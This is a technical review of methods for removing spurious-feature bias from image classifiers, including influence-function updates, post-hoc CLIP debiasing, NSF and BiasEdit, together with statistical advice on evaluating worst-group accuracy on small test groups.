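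| Coloured MNIST, 1% | 51.34% | 80.04% | 48 s | 80.41% in 1,658 s (Rebias) |
| Coloured MNIST, 5% | 77.63% | 89.26% | 56 s | 90.42% in 1,180 s (LDR) |
| CelebA, blond hair | 47.36% | 87.15% | 191 s | 84.36% in 28,860 s (group DRO) |
| CelebA, attractive | 40.59% | 68.16% | 187 s | 62.33% in 30,540 s (group DRO) |

On the hair-colour task, FMD took about three minutes and group DRO eight hours. This comparison somewhat favours FMD, because its time doesn't include training the original network or making the pairs. Average accuracy fell only from 94.90% to 93.41%.

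Chen and colleagues didn't compare the influence-based update with last-layer retraining, which needs similar data and would be a more useful baseline. Until someone tests both on the same pairs, it is unclear whether the update does better than retraining the last layer.

For coloured MNIST, the paper lists 60,000 training, 10,000 test and 10,000 separate images, but MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so some images may have been used for both correction and testing. The reported accuracies also differ between experiments. In a comparison of how many layers to update, changing the last layer raised accuracy to only 71.19% on the dataset with 1% bias-conflicting images, compared with 80.04% in the main results. Updating two layers gave 74.18%, and updating three gave 61.45%. Chen and colleagues suggest that influence estimates may be less accurate when they cover more layers.

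Skipping the training images saves most of the time. On a simpler coloured-digit task, these were the results of the three versions:

| Update | Accuracy | Bias | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.17% | 0.374 | – |
| Remove harmful training images | 90.68% | 0.118 | 36.87 s |
| Swap them for counterfactuals | 91.18% | 0.102 | 39.63 s |
| Use separate pairs | 90.42% | 0.105 | 0.059 s |

The fast version can therefore correct the bias without identifying which training images caused it, so its success doesn't confirm that a particular set of images was responsible.

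The choice of measure mattered much more than the choice of images. When Chen and colleagues updated the model to reduce the equality-of-opportunity gap instead of counterfactual bias, the gap fell from 0.224 to 0.010, but accuracy rose only to 71.12%. Updating it to reduce counterfactual bias produced nearly the same gap (0.011) and 87.90% accuracy. A classifier can almost satisfy a fairness measure and still make many mistakes because of the spurious feature.

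Later work has extended the idea without settling how well it works on larger image problems. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies FMD's update to vision models alongside other ways of making a network forget, such as training small add-on matrices (LoRA). *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* proposes, as future work, a similar update for mislabeled images that removes an image's effect under the old label and adds its effect under the corrected one. It reports linear datamodeling scores between 0.43 and 0.50 on four image datasets, so an update based on such estimates would need checking.

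### Removal, reweighting or a direct update

| | Removal (D3M) | Reweighting (FairIF) | Dropping without retraining (Fair-IJ) | Counterfactual pairs (FMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels | Validation set | Validation set | Validation set | A few hundred to a few thousand pairs |
| Main cost | Scores from many networks, then retraining | Scores from one network, then retraining | Scores from one network | Gradients for the pairs and a last-layer Hessian |
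| How to undo it | Restore the images and retrain | Reset the weights and retrain | Reload the old network | Reload the old network |
| What the scores must get right | Mostly their signs | Signs and relative sizes | Signs, sizes and the total step | Direction and size of the step |
| Tested on images | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Errors in the scores do the most damage in a direct update. After removal or reweighting, the classifier learns from the actual data, so a score that is half its correct size may lead to a poor choice of images but doesn't directly distort the network. A direct update carries the same error into the network's weights. Because summed scores often misjudge the size of an effect, it makes sense to trust the direction of an update more than its length. One can test a quarter, half and all of the step on validation images and keep the version that performs best.

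A direct update is easy to undo, but it is lost if someone later retrains the network on the original data, and the bias will come back. A corrected dataset or a saved list of example weights can be used again, so correcting the data is the better choice for someone who plans to retrain anyway. A direct update is more useful for a deployed network that would take too long to retrain, particularly if the fault lies in the last layer.

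FMD may also suit people who have the network but not its training data, though they would need to estimate the Hessian from other images. They also need to know which attribute to vary and be able to vary it. Changing the colour of a digit or the scenery behind a bird is straightforward. Image pairs meant to differ only in the hospital's scanner or a person's age will differ in other ways too, so the update may remove features that the classifier needs.

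Reweighting the data or updating the trained model may move errors to a group that nobody targeted. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines this risk by making CLIP forget one of four CelebA groups, such as young women, and measuring the effect on the others. Its methods change how CLIP classifies without using influence scores, but the same check is just as necessary after an influence-based update.

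## Testing whether the corrected classifier is less biased

Worst-group accuracy can rise after a correction even if the classifier is no less biased. The rise may be noise from a small test group, or the classifier may have switched to a different misleading feature.

### Keeping the test images separate

Images used to compute influence scores, choose how many images to remove or decide when to stop training can't be used for the final test, because they affected the correction. The final test needs a separate set of images with group labels.

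Bissoto and colleagues followed this rule with their chest X-ray network. One of its worst subgroups contained many pacemakers, so they retrained the network with group DRO to protect that subgroup. They tuned it using only the discovered subgroup labels and saved the pacemaker labels for the final test.

An experiment in *BiasEdit* shows how much the choice of checkpoint can distort a result. It trained the debiasing method SelecMix on a version of Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting images and chose the checkpoint in two ways:

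| Images used to choose the checkpoint | Accuracy on bias-conflicting test images | Accuracy on bias-aligned test images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images like the training set | 54.66% | 84.22% | 69.44% |
| The bias-conflicting test images | 83.71% | 27.94% | 55.83% |

Earlier papers used the second way and, for some datasets, reported only the accuracy on bias-conflicting images. That accuracy can be excellent even if the classifier has become much worse at ordinary images.

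Accuracy on the larger groups is equally misleading on its own because, as *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) points out, a model can do well on them using only the spurious feature. It is best to report every group's accuracy along with the average, and to state how the average weights the groups.

### What a group of 50 images can show

Bissoto and colleagues and the evaluation toolbox *meval* (2025) both use the Wilson interval to express the uncertainty of an accuracy. For a measured accuracy p on n images, the 95% interval is

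(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For a measured accuracy of 80%, this gives:

| Test images in the group | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

Testing both classifiers on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. Suppose accuracy on a group of 50 images rises from 70% to 80% because the corrected classifier fixes eight mistakes and makes three new ones. If fixes and new mistakes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 23% of the time. Even with no new mistakes, the corrected classifier would need six fixes, a gain of 12 points, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level; five would not be enough.

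The pacemaker test had labels for only 200 images. Balanced accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and each group is tested with 50 images, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%.

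*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test images, are unreliable for extremely small samples. If a classifier gets all five images in a group right, every resample also gives 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 57% to 100%.

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved and publishing group sizes and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. Bissoto and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which for eight groups means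 requiring a p-value below 0.05/8, or about 0.006.

Retraining with several seeds shows how much the results vary with the randomness of training. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates fairness corrections in early warning systems, resampled the test data but kept each method's learned parameters fixed, so its intervals cover the choice of test cases but not this variation. Training ten networks would not make up for having only 50 test images if the networks fail on mostly the same ones.

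### Two spurious features at once

Comparing a classifier's performance across labeled groups reveals only the biases that the labels cover. Bissoto and colleagues added two artifacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both correlate with the disease label. When they compared groups defined by only one artifact, they missed the much larger performance gaps caused by the other.

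UrbanCars, a benchmark from Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tests for this problem. The classifier has to tell urban cars from country cars. The images combine a car, an urban or country background, and an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The background and the object each match the class 95% of the time, independently of each other. These are the training counts for each class of 4,000 images:

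| Background | Object | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 3,610 |
| Matches | Conflicts | 190 |
| Conflicts | Matches | 190 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 10 |

With two classes there are eight groups, and both cues are misleading in only 20 of the 8,000 training images. The number of test images differs between versions of the dataset, with 500 in the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) and 1,000 in *Inference Dynamics* (2026). Dharmasiri and colleagues also used variants with only one misleading cue.

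Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that reducing reliance on one spurious feature increased reliance on others, both on UrbanCars and on ImageNet. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Code urban as +1 and country as −1, and suppose the car's appearance gives a signal that is right 90% of the time. Fitting a weighted sum of the three signals by least squares gives weights of 0.20 for the car, 0.42 for the background and 0.42 for the object. If we then balance the backgrounds within each class and refit, the weights become 0.32, 0 and 0.67. These are the outputs for an urban car whose appearance gives the right signal, where a positive number is correct:

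| Misleading cues in the image | Before | After balancing backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.03 | +0.99 |
| Background | +0.20 | +0.99 |
| Object | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| Both | −0.64 | −0.36 |

Before the correction, the effects of a misleading object and a correct background cancelled out, so the prediction depended on the car. Balancing the backgrounds removed this offsetting effect, so the classifier now misclassifies images in which only the object is misleading.

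Corrections therefore need to cover both cues. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of images that should have the same label but differ in one cue. It finds the directions in which the features differ most within the pairs and removes those directions before fitting a classifier. On UrbanCars, combining background pairs with object pairs gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either kind alone. Fast Model Debiasing, the influence-based method that uses similar pairs, would probably also need both kinds of pair.

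Matched images can directly measure a classifier's reliance on each cue. *Inference Dynamics* keeps the car the same and changes the background, removes the object, or does both. Comparing the classifier's predictions on such images before and after correction would show whether it had switched cues. To look for biases nobody has named, one can run slice discovery again on the corrected classifier, since its mistakes may have changed.

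### Debiasing large pretrained models

Many classifiers now consist of a large pretrained network, which stays frozen, and a small classifier trained on its features. Post-hoc debiasing changes those features without retraining the network. In October 2026, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, compared several such methods on UrbanCars, all using the same frozen CLIP network:

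- RoboShot asks a language model which features could help or mislead, and uses the answers to adjust the image features.
- PRISM has a language model propose misleading attributes and write scene descriptions in which they vary independently of the class. It then learns to ignore those attributes. PRISM-mini skips the learning and removes the attributes' directions from the features.
- FairerCLIP requires a person to name the attribute, and learns features that depend on it as little as possible.
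- SEMᵢ changes only the text features, suppressing parts that don't respond specifically to a class.

Neither these methods nor the one that Mertia and colleagues propose uses influence functions. They classified images either by finding the class description closest to the image in CLIP's feature space or by training a linear classifier on the corrected features. In the table, "Both misleading" is the lower of the accuracies on the two groups in which both cues conflict with the class.

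| Method | Descriptions: overall | Descriptions: both misleading | Linear: overall | Linear: both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50.00% | 0.00% | 81.18% | 38.71% |
| RoboShot | 51.81% | 0.00% | 72.40% | 8.06% |
| PRISM | 53.43% | 1.61% | 61.49% | 3.23% |
| PRISM-mini | 53.63% | 6.45% | 73.79% | 11.29% |
| FairerCLIP | 81.25% | 58.06% | 50.81% | 8.06% |
| SEMᵢ | 78.63% | 61.29% | – | – |
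| Mertia and colleagues' method | 89.78% | 81.18% | 90.59% | 81.18% |

With a linear classifier, all four existing methods did worse than no correction, except that FairerCLIP and SEMᵢ beat the plain linear classifier's 38.71% when they used class descriptions. FairerCLIP's overall accuracy with a linear classifier is close to chance, so that combination may have failed for reasons other than bias.

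The supplement gives the plain linear classifier's overall accuracy as 83.87%. That is probably the right figure, because the main text reports a 45.16-point gap between the classifier's two scores.

The accuracies on the groups with two misleading cues are mostly multiples of 1/62, which implies that each group has about 62 test images. With that many images, the 95% interval is 28% to 51% for the accuracy of 38.71% and 6% to 22% for PRISM-mini's 11.29%, so the drop is too large to be sampling noise in the test images.

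Mertia and colleagues suspected that the language model had failed to identify the inserted object as a cue, since it has no natural link to the type of car. When they gave PRISM descriptions of both cues, its linear score rose from 3.23% to 17.74%, still below the uncorrected classifier's. They think the score stayed lower because the two cues overlap in CLIP's features, so removing one leaves part of the other.

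The same four methods scored worse than no correction on Waterbirds, which has only one misleading cue, so having two cues can't be the whole explanation. With a linear classifier, they scored between 60.90% and 70.64%, compared with 73.67% for no correction. PRISM did better than the plain linear classifier on BFFHQ, the dataset of young and old faces.

Their own method selects pairs of images from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of the 986 selected pairs shared a background or an object type, compared with 18.1% of all different-class pairs. The method then learns a linear map that pushes the selected pairs apart and pulls dissimilar images of the same class together.

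The choice of pretrained network mattered nearly as much as the correction. Without correction, features from DINOv3 gave 80.65% accuracy on the group with two misleading cues. The new method raised this to 83.87%, which amounts to two more images classified correctly.

An influence-based method would be easy to add to this comparison, because the only trained part is a linear classifier.

### When changing the group proportions helps

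Data balancing, D3M and reweighting all change how much each group counts in training. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested when such changes affect a group's accuracy. They trained networks on digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, then refitted the last layer on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

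The effect of including a group in the fine-tuning data varied widely. Accuracy on older patients' chest X-rays was the same whether or not the data included such patients, but accuracy on skin images from one source fell by almost 10% when that source was missing. A group's share of the original training data, its initial accuracy and its class balance did not consistently predict how much it would benefit.

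Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how far apart the groups lie in the network's features, which they call the latent separation hypothesis. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if two groups of the same class have identical features and 1 if their features never overlap. If the distance is at most ε for each class, then for two last layers trained with different group shares,

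difference in accuracy on a group ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy.

Each classifier's accuracy on a group can differ from its overall accuracy by at most ε. With ε = 0.02 and overall accuracies one point apart, accuracy on a group can change by at most 5 points. This limit holds only if the groups have the same mix of classes or accuracy is averaged over classes.

The experiments supported the hypothesis. For a network that sorted digits into odd and even, the distance between digits over 5 and digits under 5 was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. Accuracy changed with the share of high and low digits but not with the share of colours. Separation also correlated with sensitivity to group shares on the real datasets, including when Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks. Reducing the separation by about 13% during training had a small effect, lowering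 the sensitivity from 0.01 to 0.00.

In two large radiology models, balancing by X-ray view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 points (2 according to a figure caption), while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Measuring separation before balancing could therefore save effort, although estimates for small groups tend to be too high.

A spurious correlation may still need correcting even when group shares have little effect. Alloula and colleagues changed how common an attribute was, and they describe the differences between their groups as non-spurious. A version of Waterbirds could have equal numbers of land and water backgrounds and still show 95% of birds against their usual background. Correcting that correlation requires changing the proportions of backgrounds within each class.

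### Comparison with methods that don't use influence

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, introduced a fast correction called NSF. It starts from an ordinarily trained network and works as follows:

1. Find the centre of each class in the network's features, and mark the images that lie closer to another class's centre.
2. Average the marked and unmarked images of each class separately, and take the midpoint as the class's unbiased centre.
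3. Learn a rescaling of the features that moves images towards the unbiased centre of their class.
4. Refit the final layer, drawing equally from the unmarked images and the marked ones that the rescaling has brought back to their own class.

In the paper's simplified model, the marked images are exactly the bias-conflicting ones if

(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1,

where ρ is the share of bias-aligned images and B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the real one. At ρ = 0.95, B has to exceed only about 1.05. On real data, step 1 would probably also mark mislabelled images.

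With a ResNet-50 and no group labels, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 72.60% to 91.12% on Waterbirds and from 47.20% to 84.27% on CelebA. These figures are averages over ten seeds. Average accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on Waterbirds but by about 7 on CelebA. The correction takes seconds once the original network is trained.

The image-editing method *BiasEdit* can change the class shown in a photograph as well as the misleading attribute. On Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting training images, it raised accuracy on bias-conflicting test images from 21.74% to 58.28%, while accuracy on bias-aligned ones fell from 95.09% to 91.49%. The mean of the two accuracies after editing was 74.88%. It was still 74.07% with a training set no larger than the original, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain. On a version of CelebA in which both gender and age were linked to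 smiling, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.90% to 63.41%.

Neither paper includes an influence-based correction, and their set-ups on Waterbirds differ from those of the influence papers:

| Method | Network | Bias-conflicting training images | Group labels | Compared with an influence-based method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | ResNet-18 | 5% | Validation set | Yes, its own variant |
| Self-influence fine-tuning | ResNet-50 | 5% | None | Yes, other influence estimates |
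| NSF | ResNet-50 | 5% | None | No |
| BiasEdit | ResNet-18, not pretrained | 0% in the main test | None | No |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | Frozen CLIP | 5% | None | No |

D3M's comparison covers older corrections such as group DRO and last-layer retraining, but none of the newer methods in the table. Self-influence fine-tuning and NSF have the most similar set-ups, but ordinary training scored 68.74% in one paper and 72.60% in the other, so the final scores can't show which correction is better.

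A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same ten trained ResNet-50s, with last-layer retraining as a baseline, and test all the resulting classifiers on the same images. Repeating the comparison on UrbanCars would show whether either method replaces one misleading cue with another.
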